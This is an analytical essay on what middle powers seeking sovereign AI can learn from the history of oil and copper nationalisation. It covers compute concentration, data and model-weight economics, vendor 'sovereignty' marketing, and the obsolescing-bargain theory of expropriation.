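# What middle powers can learn from resource nationalism in pursuing sovereign AI

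## Resource nationalism and sovereign AI: the background

Resource nationalism is a state's effort to take more control over the natural resources on its territory, or more income from them. Sovereign AI is a state's capacity to develop, run or govern artificial intelligence on its own terms. Governments that pursue either one start in a similar position, wanting control over something that foreign firms finance, run and understand better than they do. In 1950, a government that hosted an oil company had little idea what the oil cost to produce and few engineers who could pump it. A government that adopts AI in 2026 mostly rents computing power from American firms and buys access to models it cannot inspect. Yew and colleagues have also compared AI to oil, and the comparison is useful because there is half a century of results from states that took over their oil and copper.

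### The instruments of resource nationalism

The mildest measures are royalties and taxes. A royalty is charged on each tonne or barrel whether or not the company makes a profit, while a profits tax takes a share of any profit. The Democratic Republic of the Congo, which controls more than 70% of world cobalt production, has added a "super-profit" tax, according to *The new mercantilism of resource nationalism*, an essay from the free-market foundation ECAEF. A state can also become part-owner, as in Chile, where the state copper company, Codelco, took 51% of a lithium venture with the private firm SQM.

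Processing rules intervene further in a company's business by requiring it to refine or manufacture the material domestically before export. Indonesia banned exports of raw nickel ore from 2020, and mining companies built smelters there to keep their access to the ore. Export limits restrict how much material leaves the country. In late 2025, for example, Congo replaced a total ban on cobalt exports with quotas. The most extreme measure is expropriation, in which the state takes the asset. Mexico declared lithium the property of the nation in 2022, cancelled private concessions and reserved the mineral for a new state company. The Chinese firm Ganfeng Lithium has gone to arbitration over its loss.

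This ladder ranks the instruments by legal form, which does not always match how much they harm an investor. ECAEF points out that a quota or an export ban can strip a mining right of its value while the company still holds the title. Lawyers call this indirect expropriation.

### From concessions to takeovers

For the first half of the twentieth century, most oil outside the United States and the Soviet Union came from concessions. A concession gave one company the exclusive right to find and sell the oil under a huge area for decades. In 1901 the shah of Persia granted William Knox D'Arcy, a British investor, the rights to the oil in most of the country for sixty years, in return for £20,000 in cash, £20,000 in shares and 16% of annual net profits. The company chose where to drill and how much to pump, and later concession holders also set the price on which the host's income depended.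 Mexico expropriated its foreign oil companies in 1938 and Iran in 1951, but most hosts bargained within the system. By the end of 1950, Venezuela and Saudi Arabia had won an even split of profits.

On 14 December 1962, after a decade of debate, the UN General Assembly adopted Resolution 1803, *Permanent Sovereignty over Natural Resources*, by 87 votes to 2, with 12 abstentions. Under the resolution, peoples and nations have a permanent right to the resources in their territory and may set the conditions on which foreign capital enters. A state may nationalise on grounds of public utility, security or national interest, but must pay the owner "appropriate compensation" in accordance with its own rules and international law.

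Both sides could accept that wording because it left open how much compensation a state owed. The United States had insisted since its 1938 dispute with Mexico that compensation be "prompt, adequate and effective", and it could read "appropriate" that way. Host governments could read it as whatever their own courts thought fair, and in 1974 a majority in the General Assembly backed a text much closer to the host governments' reading. Paragraph 8 also required states to observe in good faith the investment agreements they had "freely entered into". Many governments doubted that a contract signed under colonial rule, or by a ruler with only one bidder, had been entered into freely.

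The takeovers came in quick succession. Algeria took 51% of the French oil companies' operations in February 1971, and Chile nationalised its large American-owned copper mines that July. Iraq seized the Iraq Petroleum Company in 1972. Libya took majority stakes in most of its remaining foreign producers in 1973, Kuwait completed its takeover in 1975, and Venezuela nationalised its oil industry on 1 January 1976. Saudi Arabia bought out Aramco, the American consortium that ran its fields, in stages, raising its stake to 25% in 1973, 60% in 1974 and 100% by 1980. By then the companies that had once owned most of the Middle East's oil were buying it from the region's governments or producing it for a fee.

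### Middle powers

International relations scholars have never agreed on what a middle power is (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026). The term is narrower in AI policy. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) applies it to a jurisdiction that has no developer of frontier models, the most capable AI models, but whose market, regional influence or rule-making gives it some leverage over how companies deploy them. The paper uses the definition of a frontier model in California's Senate Bill 53 (2025), which covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Mistral AI in France and Cohere in Canada both train general-purpose models, but their estimated training compute is below this threshold.

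Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) defines middle powers as the countries that cannot compete with the United States and China in AI but still aim to influence it, which gives a similar group. In practice, a middle power is a state other than those two that has real economic or diplomatic weight but hosts no developer of the most capable models. Japan, India, Britain, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates all fit. One large enough training run would put France over the threshold that Schwab and colleagues use, but France would still depend on foreign chips.

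### What people mean by sovereign AI

The chip designer Nvidia did much to popularize the phrase "sovereign AI". Late in 2023 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, began to argue that every country should have its own AI, trained on domestic data and built on local infrastructure, according to The Economist's *Nvidia's lucrative new Artificial Intelligence customers are foreign governments*. Lee's *What Is Sovereign AI?* gives Nvidia's definition of the term as a nation's capability to produce AI with its own infrastructure, data, workforce and business networks. A government that buys a large number of Nvidia chips becomes more sovereign by this definition, even if Nvidia or the US government later restricts further shipments.

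Governments tend to use the term "sovereign AI" for whatever they are funding. Britain's Sovereign AI Unit, part of the technology ministry, works as a government fund for company founders, according to the OECD's *UK Sovereign AI Unit* (2026). Saudi Arabia has put its money into Humain, a state-owned company that develops Arabic-language models. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, treats the subject as one of dependence, and has said that there is "no such thing as happy vassalage".

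Researchers usually define AI sovereignty by the choices a state still has. Chatham House describes it as the ability to influence, develop and deploy AI in line with national interests. The University of Cambridge's AI initiative, ai@cam, asks in *Navigating AI Sovereignty* (2025) whether Britain can still make strategic choices about the technology. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) treats sovereignty as a spectrum rather than a choice between fully open and fully closed.

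*Sovereign AI* (Singh and Sengupta, 2025), a paper by two Accenture researchers, expresses the spectrum as a formula. It scores a country from 0 to 1 on each of four pillars: data (D), computing power (C), models (M) and norms (local languages and values). Overall sovereignty is a weighted average of the four scores. Spending raises each score with diminishing returns, and the model score also gets a bonus of θ × D × C, where θ measures how strongly data and computing power reinforce each other. Because the bonus is a product, it is largest for a given total of D and C when the two are equal. A country that scores 0.9 on data and 0.1 on computing power gets a bonus of 0.09θ, while one that scores 0.5 on both gets 0.25θ. Under this formula, a country gets the most from its budget when the last dollar spent on each pillar adds the same amount to overall sovereignty.

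Singh and Sengupta's analysis is weakest in its treatment of risk. They assume that the cost of exposure to foreigners rises linearly with openness, though they allow that it could rise at an increasing rate. Neither version captures the sudden harm done when a supplier stops delivering.

*The Rise of Sovereign AI*, from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), counts a project as sovereign AI if a government backs it, ties it to national strategic interests and puts material public money into domestic computing, models or data. The August 2026 edition lists 184 projects, in 67 countries according to CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026). The list measures spending and intent, not control. For example, it includes the $3.5 billion Abu Dhabi Sovereign AI Cloud, which runs on Nvidia chips and is operated by the American company Oracle. Abu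 Dhabi does control where its government data is kept, which is inside the emirate. The label "sovereign" is therefore of little use without specifying which part of the system the state controls.

### The AI stack and who holds it

Those parts make up the AI stack, the layers AI depends on: minerals, chipmaking equipment, chips, energy and data centres, cloud services, data, models and applications. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the stack more finely, into 14 layers and 137 elements, including helium. *Unpacking the AI supply chain* explains that high fixed costs, economies of scale and network effects tend to concentrate much of the stack among a few suppliers.

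At the bottom of the AI supply chain, China holds about 90% of the rare earths that chipmaking requires, Ruberry (2026) reported in *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China*. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of the machines that print the finest circuits. Nvidia's chips account for over 60% of the world's AI computing power, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, whoever designed it.

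Compute means the specialised chips and data centres that train and run AI. CNAS places 90% of the computing power for frontier AI in the United States and China together, and this is the figure usually given. CNAS took it from data that the research group Epoch AI published in June 2025, so it is older than the index's latest edition. CSET gives a split of 75% American and 15% Chinese. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026) puts almost three-quarters of advanced AI clusters on American soil in May 2025. These figures agree so closely that they probably come from the same data, so they should count as one piece of evidence.

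In October 2026 Epoch AI published an estimate based on a different method. Nearly all advanced AI chips go through Taiwan for packaging, so customs records show where they go next. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that, by this count, 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. The rest of the world has a little under a fifth, compared with a tenth in the older estimate. The difference comes from the change in method and does not show that middle powers are catching up. In the customs data, the American share has been rising and reached 78% of new compute in the first half of 2026, according to a Taiwanese news report by 何 (2026), *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*.

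A country can host AI chips that foreign companies own, as when Microsoft owns a data centre outside Frankfurt. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Liu and Turobov distinguish location from ownership for every element of the stack. Swiss companies hold nine positions in the supply chain while Switzerland hosts one; Vietnamese companies hold one while Vietnam hosts four. Neither kind of position gives a government control by itself. Like Vietnam today, the oil states of 1950 hosted production by companies based abroad.

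American and Chinese companies have also built virtually all of the top-ranked models, CNAS finds. Most other governments that want a national model adapt an open-weight one, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run without the developer. Of the 25 national projects that disclose their starting model, 14 used Llama, from the American company Meta. Data is the layer where a state already has something of its own, such as health records or text in its national language, but only 9% of the projects in the index concern data.

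### Training and inference

Training sets a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its answers. Inference is running the finished model to answer questions or do work. OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT, split its compute roughly evenly in 2025 between inference and research and training combined, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). In 2024, at least, most of the research and training compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. A government that budgets for only one training run therefore leaves out most of the compute a leading laboratory pays for.

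Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had computing power equivalent to about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025. SK Telecom trained A.X K1, a large model in the South Korean government's sovereign AI programme, on at most 1,536 chips of similar speed, less than a thousandth of OpenAI's total.

Training and inference also expose a state to foreign suppliers in different ways. A state that loses access to new chips keeps the models it has already trained and can run them for as long as its old hardware lasts. A state that relies on a foreign model over the internet can lose the service in a day, as users of Anthropic's most advanced models found in June 2026, when Washington forced the American company to withdraw them. A state can also lose control of inference if it doesn't maintain that control. Singh and Sengupta warn that updates, user feedback and links to outside services can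 reintroduce foreign dependence into a model that began as domestic.

### Four questions for the comparison

The history of oil and copper bears on four questions that middle powers now face.

- **Who gains bargaining power over time?** Oil companies lost it once they had sunk money into wells that they could not move. A foreign company that builds a data centre also sinks its money, but the chips inside age within a few years and the host needs new ones.
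- **What does dependence on foreign technology cost?** Some states seized an industry and then found that they could not run it. The AI version of that bill may arrive sooner, because a chip supplier or a model developer can refuse to sell from one day to the next.
- **Can suppliers act together?** Oil exporters formed a lasting cartel and most other commodity producers failed. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan each hold something that AI developers need, and it is unclear whether they could agree to withhold it, or would dare to.
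- **What follows for AI safety?** Dangerous models can do harm well outside the country that built them. National AI programmes could give more governments the skill to test such models and the standing to demand limits on them. They could also add competitors to a race that is already hard to slow.

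## Which parts of AI resemble a natural resource

Oil gave its host governments income and control because it had six properties at once. Its value alone did not make it easy to nationalise. A software company is also valuable, but if a government seized one, the staff might resign and leave it with little more than an office building. Each layer of the AI stack has only some of the six properties, so the history of oil fits some layers much better than others.

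### Six properties that made state control pay

An oilfield cannot be moved to a country with lower taxes. Oil also earns a rent, meaning income above what is needed to keep an asset in production. Suppose a barrel sells for $70 and costs $10 to produce, including a normal return for the investor. The host government can take almost all of the remaining $60 and the company will still pump. If the barrel costs $65 to produce, a $6 tax will stop production.

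Oil also lasts in the ground, so a government that accepted a bad contract in 1950 still had most of its oil to bargain over in 1970. But using oil destroys it, so customers have to come back for more, and two buyers can't burn the same barrel.

The material must also be hard for customers to replace, and this can change. Before the First World War, Chile produced almost 80% of the world's nitrates, and Germany relied on them for explosives until a British blockade cut off the supply. *The Logic of Strategic Assets* (Ding and Dafoe, 2020) uses nitrates as an example of dangerous dependence, where supply is concentrated and substitutes are few. But German chemists had already learned to make nitrates using nitrogen from the air, and by the 1930s synthetic nitrates had taken most of Chile's market.

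Finally, a state can sell oil without the previous owner's continuing help. Any refinery that handles the grade can use a cargo of crude, whoever pumped it. (Pumping it is harder, as several governments found out.)

Ding and Dafoe judge how "strategic" an asset is by multiplying three factors: its importance, its externalities (the benefits and risks that the firms trading it ignore), and how far those externalities fall on one nation and not its rivals. An asset that scores zero on any factor is therefore not strategic. Machine guns matter to every army but do not count as strategic, since nearly any state can build or buy them. The formula helps a government decide which assets deserve its attention, but whether the government could earn money from an asset, or keep it useful after a takeover, depends more on the six properties.

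Oil has all six and copper has nearly all of them. Nothing in the AI stack does.

| Asset | Fixed to a place | Rent above cost | Slow to wear out | Used up by use | Hard to substitute | Saleable without the owner's continuing help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil | Yes | High in good fields | Yes | Yes | Yes, for years at a time | Yes |
| Copper | Yes | Depends on ore and price | Yes | Ore yes; metal is recyclable | Partly (aluminium, scrap) | Yes |
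| Land and power for data centres | Yes | Modest, higher where power is scarce | Yes | Land no; electricity yes | Partly (other countries) | Mostly |
| Chips | No | Very high, but goes to the designer | No | No, but one job at a time | Yes | Partly (software) |
| Chipmaking equipment | No | High, goes to the maker | Yes, with servicing | No | Yes, for the most advanced | No |
| Data | No | Depends on the buyer | Varies; much goes stale | No | Varies | Partly (updates) |
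| Model weights | No | High only while secret and among the best | No | No | Only for the best models | Yes, once someone has the file |
| Skilled people | No | Goes mostly to them and their employer | Yes, if skills stay current | No, but one job at a time | Yes, at the top | No |

### Land and power

Sites and electricity are the parts of AI most like oil. A data centre occupies land in the host country and draws on a grid that the host government usually regulates and sometimes owns. Power used by a data centre is not available to an aluminium smelter or to households, so the host gives something up with each sale, as an oil exporter does.

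The rent from hosting data centres is smaller than it looks, because they can serve distant users over fibre-optic cable. Suppose a company would save $500 million over a data centre's life by building in Norway rather than in its next-best location. Norway can charge up to about $500 million before the company builds elsewhere. A host can charge more for work that has to stay close to users or inside its legal borders.

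Hosting data centres can still be useful for reasons other than income. *Which 'AI Sovereignty' Are You Buying?* (Huynh, 2026) describes how Malaysia hosts both Amazon and Alibaba data centres, which preserves an exit option if relations with either supplier worsen. But this also makes infrastructure on Malaysian soil subject to American and Chinese law. The home governments of oil companies did not have quite that kind of legal reach into foreign oil fields.

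### Chips, the machines that make them, and the people

Chips earn the largest rent in the AI stack, but almost none of it goes to the country where they are installed. Nvidia made $65.3 billion in net income on revenue of $115.8 billion in the quarter ending 25 October 2026, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). That is 56 cents of profit on each dollar of sales after research, wages and tax. A government can tax the data centre that houses the chips, but the data centre's owner has already paid Nvidia's price. The chips are like imported drilling rigs in an oil industry where the rig maker earns more than the oilfield.

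A seized drilling rig would work for decades, but chips lose value quickly as newer ones arrive. This difference changes the bargaining between investors and host countries.

Buyers of AI chips have few suppliers to choose from. Snow, in *The myth of AI independence*, puts Nvidia's share of the market at roughly 90% and points out that AMD, its only serious rival, is also American. Stanford's figure of just over 60% is Nvidia's share of the world's AI computing power, a total that includes chips Google and Amazon designed and mostly run in their own data centres. Snow's figure is probably the better guide for a government that wants to buy its own hardware. Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues (2026) found in *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, a survey of what vendors sell to governments, that switching from Nvidia to AMD or Intel would also mean rewriting a lot of code.

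Chipmaking equipment is as hard to replace as the chips and lasts much longer. But it fails the last test, because the most advanced machines need the maker's engineers, spare parts and software to keep running. A government that seized ASML's machines from a factory would soon have trouble using them. The maker keeps the leverage, and so does the state that can license or block the maker's exports.

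Using that leverage can weaken it. When Ding and Dafoe wrote in 2020, American firms held about half the world market for chipmaking equipment. Export controls would exploit China's dependence on those firms, but the lost sales could go to European or Japanese competitors, and equipment makers use revenue to develop their next generation of machines. Oil producers that cut output also lose customers to rivals, but they still have the unsold oil.

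Skilled people are the part of AI least like an oilfield, because they can leave and take their knowledge with them. Ding and Dafoe note that a country that receives skilled migrants gets their knowledge for free, since the country they left paid for their education. A middle power that trains a researcher who then moves to California has exported something valuable without being paid for it. It can offer better salaries or more computing power to keep people, but it cannot expropriate them.

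### Why "data is the new oil" misleads

Unlike oil, data is not used up when people use it, and most of its other differences from oil follow from that. People have called data "the new oil" since at least 2006, and the phrase appeals to governments without a leading AI company because every country has data.

Economists call data nonrival because many firms can use the same medical records or driving data at once (Jones and Tonetti 2020, *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*). In slides on the same research, Tonetti contrasts data with coffee, a computer and a doctor, which, like oil, can serve only so many people at a time. Withholding data is therefore more wasteful than withholding oil. A state can leave oil in the ground and sell it next year, perhaps at a better price, but it saves nothing by refusing to license its health records, because using them would not have consumed them, and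 meanwhile they get older. Jones and Tonetti worry about firms that hoard data for fear that competitors will use it to overtake them, and a government that hoards data out of national pride causes the same loss.

Selling data is awkward too. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2025) describes a "verification paradox" in which buyers cannot judge a dataset's quality without examining it, but examining it makes copying possible. An oil trader, by contrast, can learn about a whole cargo by testing a small sample. Data buyers also often cannot tell from the dataset whether the seller had the right to sell it, since that depends on copyright and on consent that other people gave years earlier.

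The value of data also depends on what the buyer already has. A large archive of Icelandic text would help a model trained on little Icelandic but add almost nothing to one already trained on most of that text. Using data also requires chips. In Singh and Sengupta's formula, a country with no computing power gets no bonus for its data, however much it holds.

The known prices for data are modest. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas compiled a list of deals from public announcements, company filings and press reports. Google pays the forum site Reddit $60 million a year, OpenAI pays the publisher News Corp more than $250 million over five years, and the publisher HarperCollins licenses books at $5,000 each. Nvidia's profit in its latest quarter was about $30 million an hour, so two hours of profit would cover Reddit's annual fee. Most deals are private and some may be much larger, but there is no sign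 yet of a rent that could support a national budget. Of the 24 major deals on the list, only 7 paid the people who had created the data, and the rest paid intermediaries. Much of what a government might call national data is likewise held by platforms that can license it without asking the state.

Contracts and privacy law can make data scarce again. *Pricing the Unpriced Asset* (2026), a paper on how companies should value data in their accounts, points out that only one buyer can hold an exclusive licence, and that each additional non-exclusive licence can lower the value of the others. Health records may be the data most like oil, because the law already limits who can hold them. A state that sells exclusive access to its health records could get a good price, but it would give up the wide use that Jones and Tonetti see as the main social benefit of data.

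Oderinwale and Kazlauskas are more hopeful about data markets. They argue that grain and oil were also too varied to trade at a standard price until grading rules and reference prices made them comparable. Grading would help with data's variety, but it would not prevent copying, which was not a problem for grain merchants.

### Model weights

A model's weights are its trained parameters, stored as a file. In *Consumers should own their data*, Jones and Tonetti treat a trained machine-learning system as nonrival, meaning that one firm can use it without leaving less for others. Copying the file costs almost nothing compared with training the model, and anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer's help.

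The rent from weights therefore depends on secrecy. Companies with the best models mostly keep the weights on their own servers or a cloud provider's and sell answers over the internet, so customers never hold the weights. If a developer publishes the weights, the rent largely disappears. This makes weights a poor target for nationalisation, though a middle power can benefit from downloading published ones. The value of a domestic developer lies mostly in its ability to train the next model, which depends on its staff and on imported chips.

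### Sovereignty as a product

The companies that hold the rent-earning parts of the AI stack usually advertise them to governments as sovereignty rather than as chips and cloud contracts. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) compares this with how Western oil companies in the Middle East presented their concessions as partnership. The paper draws on Nvidia's blog posts tagged "sovereign" from 2019 to December 2025, and on material from Google, Microsoft and Amazon about sovereign clouds and from Meta, Cohere and Hugging Face about multilingual models.

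For hardware, Yew and colleagues compare Nvidia with Aramco while it was still American-owned. Nvidia describes its projects with governments as partnerships that will make a country a leader in AI. Aramco called its business the "Arabian-American Partnership" and hired historians and political scientists to help tell a story in which it brought science and technology to a young nation. The Saudi monarchy also benefited, because Aramco's historians supported its territorial claims. Yew and colleagues think both sides benefit today too. The government gets to announce a national ambition, and the vendor gets a customer with land and electricity. Nvidia, for example, has lobbied the Japanese government to generate more power for AI.

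Cloud companies have responded to worries about American jurisdiction much as the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company responded to disputes in Iran. Under the D'Arcy concession, Persia received a share of net profits, which depended on what the company counted as profit. Disputes over profits and labour kept breaking out, and the company often responded with a new formula for calculating royalties. Drawing on the historian Katayoun Shafiee, Yew and colleagues argue that the formulas turned the political question of who should control the oil into a technical question about rates. Cloud companies now offer encryption and promise to keep data inside Europe. These measures give customers some protection, but Snow reports that Microsoft, when asked by French legislators, could not guarantee that French citizens' data would not go to the United States without French approval. In Iran the formulas only delayed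 the conflict over control, and the country nationalised its oil in 1951.

Vendors promote AI models as a way to preserve languages and cultures. Yew and colleagues contrast this with the pay of the people who prepare the training data. The data-labelling company Scale AI paid $21.55 an hour for work in German and $1.43 an hour for work in Telugu, a language spoken by tens of millions of Indians. In the 1950s, BP's oil operations in the Persian Gulf divided jobs and pay by race and nationality.

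Most of the evidence about AI here is marketing material, and Yew and colleagues chose the Nvidia posts because the posts used the word "sovereign". That is a reasonable way to study how vendors talk, but it can't show whether governments get a bad deal. Meinhardt and colleagues come closer to answering that by examining the products on sale. They found that many projects do keep sensitive records in the country and give local developers their first real access to AI chips, but that the products tend to change how countries depend on American companies without ending that dependence. Nvidia promises countries ownership of their AI, while OpenAI says openly that it sells access and that true independence is unrealistic for most countries.

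Governments also use the language of partnership. *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez, 2026) describes how the Trump administration now offers other countries "sovereign AI" built on American technology.

### Buyers and sellers

The main limit of the comparison, as Yew and colleagues acknowledge, is that AI companies come to a country to supply a resource, whereas oil companies came to get one that was already there. They add that this difference can hide what AI companies take in return, such as electricity or the data people generate by using the systems. Iceland, for example, gave OpenAI data in its partnership to preserve the Icelandic language, and Meinhardt and colleagues describe such trades as an option for countries that lack capital. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's former chief executive, has urged countries to treat data as a natural resource and not to export it for others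 to "refine" and sell back. To follow that advice, countries would have to buy equipment to process the data, which Nvidia sells.

Still, governments mostly pay AI companies, whereas in 1950 oil companies paid host governments, which could threaten to raise the price or close the wells. Meinhardt and colleagues cite an estimate that sovereign AI brings Nvidia about $30 billion, or 14% of its revenue, and they count 25 countries where Nvidia has led or supported the building of what it calls AI factories. If those 25 accounted for all of that revenue, the average country would provide a little over half a percent of Nvidia's sales. Losing one would barely affect Nvidia, whereas the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company got most of its crude from Iran.

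García-Herrero and Dutta (2026), in *Programmable Sovereignty*, call the buyers' position the "N-2 problem". If sovereignty means being able to own and reproduce the whole AI stack, only the United States and, to a lesser extent, China can have it, and every other state depends on one or both. This is accurate for the stack as a whole but omits what some of those states sell. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* describes middle powers and emerging economies as both suppliers and consumers. The Netherlands sells chipmaking machines, South Korea sells memory chips, and the Gulf states offer power and land.

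The lessons of oil and copper therefore depend on a state's role. The history of cartels and export limits is about sellers, so it is relevant to the Dutch government when it decides who may buy ASML's machines, but much less so to a government buying chips. For a state that hosts foreign data centres, the closest match is concession contracts. One difference is that a data-centre company can often build elsewhere until it has spent its money. OpenAI, for instance, shelved its Stargate data-centre project in Britain.

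Countries that buy computing power can look to a different precedent, the oil importers. After Arab producers cut off oil exports to the United States and the Netherlands in 1973, importing countries founded the International Energy Agency and agreed to hold emergency stocks and share supplies in a crisis. A similar sharing agreement might work for computing power. Stockpiling chips would work less well because, unlike oil, they become outdated within a few years.

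Like countries buying AI today, the oil states depended on foreign companies for know-how. Yew and colleagues note that British oil companies ran training programmes that made workers more productive but did not prepare them to run the industry. Nvidia says it has trained more than 100,000 AI developers in India. Its NeMo software for building models is open source, but using it in a commercial product requires a licence that starts at $4,500 per chip per year, so people who learn on NeMo tend to keep relying on Nvidia. Yew and colleagues suggest measuring how much knowledge a sovereign AI deal transfers, based on the score that Aramco, now state-owned, uses to rate its suppliers on training Saudis, doing research in the country and paying Saudi wages. A government could put such a score in the contract before it buys, when it has the most influence over the terms.

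Some states hold several roles at once. South Korea sells memory to the companies that make AI chips and buys finished AI chips for its national models. If it restricted memory exports, it would put its own chip supply at risk.

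## How bargaining power shifts after the investment is made

Before a company builds a mine or a data centre, it can threaten to build in another country, but once it has built, that threat is no longer credible. Raymond Vernon, a Harvard economist, made this change central to *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), a book about multinational companies and their host states. He argued that a foreign investor gets its best terms at the start and that the host government can impose worse ones as time passes, a pattern known as the obsolescing bargain. The book came out the year Algeria and Chile made their takeovers, and it became the best-known account of why such takeovers happened.

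### How the bargain wears out

*From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) describes how this shift happens. At first the company is stronger, because it can choose among several countries and has money and skills that the host lacks. The host therefore offers low taxes and other favours. Then the company sinks its capital into shafts, roads and smelters that it cannot take away. If the mine does better than expected, profits flow abroad and the original contract starts to look like a bad deal to the host. Meanwhile local people learn the business, so the government needs the company less. It asks for higher taxes or a share in the mine, and may eventually take all of it.

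Once a company has sunk its capital into a project, the host government can demand much more. Suppose a mine costs $4 billion to build and earns $900 million a year after running costs, and the company needs $600 million a year to make the investment worthwhile. Before construction, the government can charge at most $300 million a year, because the company will not build at any higher tax. After construction, the company cannot recover the $4 billion by leaving, so it will keep mining as long as it earns anything above its running costs after tax. The government can now charge almost $900 million a year, even though the ore and its price have not changed, but companies will not build a second mine on those terms.

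A host country's threat of a takeover became believable as its own people learned to run the industry. In 1962, the year Algeria became independent, 9 of the 571 managers and engineers in its oil industry were Algerian. In 1971, when Algeria took its 51% stake, 970 of 1,351 were.

Chile is the classic case for copper. Moran (1975), in *Multinational Corporations and the Politics of Dependence*, describes how resentment of *dependencia*, the sense that outsiders decided the nation's fate, can push a country to take control of an industry. Chile set up a government copper department in 1955, which helped its officials learn more about how the American companies produced and sold the metal. The government negotiated part-ownership in the 1960s and nationalised the industry in 1971.

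The two main American companies, Kennecott and Anaconda, fared very differently. According to Eden and colleagues' summary of Moran's research, Kennecott had built alliances in Chile and abroad, so a seizure would do the Chilean government more harm, and the company recovered nearly the full value of its investment. Anaconda had no allies inside the country and got nothing from the government that took its mines. Both companies had sunk capital in Chile, which explains why Chile could take the mines but not how much it eventually paid for them.

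### Counting the takeovers

Stephen Kobrin, a management professor, compiled the record of seizures in developing countries from 1960 to 1979 that most later researchers have used. He counted "acts", defining an act as the forced sale of any number of firms in one industry, in one country, in one year. Without that rule, Sri Lanka's seizure of 233 tea estates would have counted for far more than Chile's seizure of Anaconda. His data therefore show how often governments decided to seize firms, but little about the value they took.

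Kennedy (1992), in *Relations between transnational corporations and Governments of host countries*, reports 598 acts in 79 developing countries over a slightly longer period, 1960 to 1985. The number began to rise in the mid-1960s, peaked in the 1970s and fell steeply after 1980. This timing fits Vernon's theory, since much of the oil and copper investment was decades old by the 1970s.

The theory has more trouble explaining which governments did the seizing. Just 28 of the more than 300 governments that held power in those countries carried out 374 of the 598 acts, and they took banks, farms and factories as well as mines. Nineteen of the 28 came to power through coups, revolutions or violent struggles for independence. Kennedy concludes that these governments were reacting against dependence on foreigners, above all former colonial rulers, rather than calculating their bargaining power.

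Kobrin gave four reasons for the decline in seizures. Governments had already taken nearly all of the foreign oil and mining industry by 1976, memories of colonial rule were fading, and many states needed foreign capital after the oil shocks. Kobrin put most weight on the fourth reason, the growing skill of host governments, which could now tax and regulate a company without owning it. If that is right, the number of seizures is a poor measure of the obsolescing bargain, because a government with enough bargaining power may never have to seize a company that will accept a higher tax.

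Minor (1994) found that the number of seizures stayed low through 1992 and expected seizures to remain rare. Oil prices later rose, and in December 2006 Shell sold control of the Sakhalin-2 oil and gas project to Gazprom, Russia's state gas company, after a Russian environmental agency threatened its licence. In June 2007, ExxonMobil and ConocoPhillips abandoned multi-billion-dollar investments in Venezuela.

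Sergei Guriev, Anton Kolotilin and Konstantin Sonin directly tested the link between oil prices and nationalisation. Their first version, summarised on VoxEU, covered 73 oil nationalisations between 1960 and 2002, and the published version, *Determinants of Expropriation in the Oil Sector* (2011), extended the period to 2006. They asked why a government would seize oil fields when the price jumps, since it could tax the windfall and leave the company to run them, which the company usually does better than the state. No outside authority can enforce such a deal. The government is both a party to the contract and its enforcer, so the company is safe only while the government gains more from keeping its word than from breaking it.

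Suppose a seizure gives the government the company's share of this year's profit but costs it $1.5 billion over the following years, because it runs the fields less well than the company did. The government loses by seizing in a normal year, when the company's share is $1 billion, but gains if a price spike lifts that share to $3 billion. A government that expects to leave office soon, or that no parliament or court could stop, will care less about the later losses.

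The data fit this account. Governments were more likely to nationalise when the oil price was above its long-run trend and when there were few checks on their power. Both results held when the researchers compared each country only with itself over time, so permanent national traits, such as a colonial past, cannot explain them. The results add to Vernon's argument without refuting it. A company is vulnerable from the day it finishes building an oilfield, and the oil price has a lot to do with when the government acts.

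*Why do leaders nationalize the oil industry?* (Mahdavi 2014) reached similar conclusions with a different measure, the founding of a national oil company, in 65 producing countries from 1945 to 2005. It also found that takeovers came in waves, probably because each one that went unpunished made the next less risky. Iran was an exception because it nationalized its oil in 1951, when prices were low. Mahdavi explains that Britain had earned more than Iran from Iranian oil for two decades, while the United States and Saudi Arabia split the profits from Saudi oil almost equally. A company can therefore lower its risk of a takeover by offering better terms early.

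Not everyone sees high prices as the main cause of seizures. Minor, in *Reassessing the link between political stability and expropriation propensity*, reran an earlier study of 50 countries and found that political violence explained only about 6.5% of the variation in seizures. The best predictor in that study was unstable export earnings, which Minor reads as a sign of economic trouble. But earnings are unstable in both booms and slumps, so the finding may be compatible with the evidence from oil.

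### Industries where the company kept its power

The theory did much worse in manufacturing. *Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries* (Kobrin, 1987) examined 563 subsidiaries of American manufacturers in 49 developing countries. Bargaining power did explain how much of each subsidiary the parent owned, but it had no inherent tendency to shift to the host country. High-technology companies were especially good at keeping their bargaining power. Ownership is a narrow measure, since a parent can keep every share and still pay more tax, but other research has reached similar conclusions.

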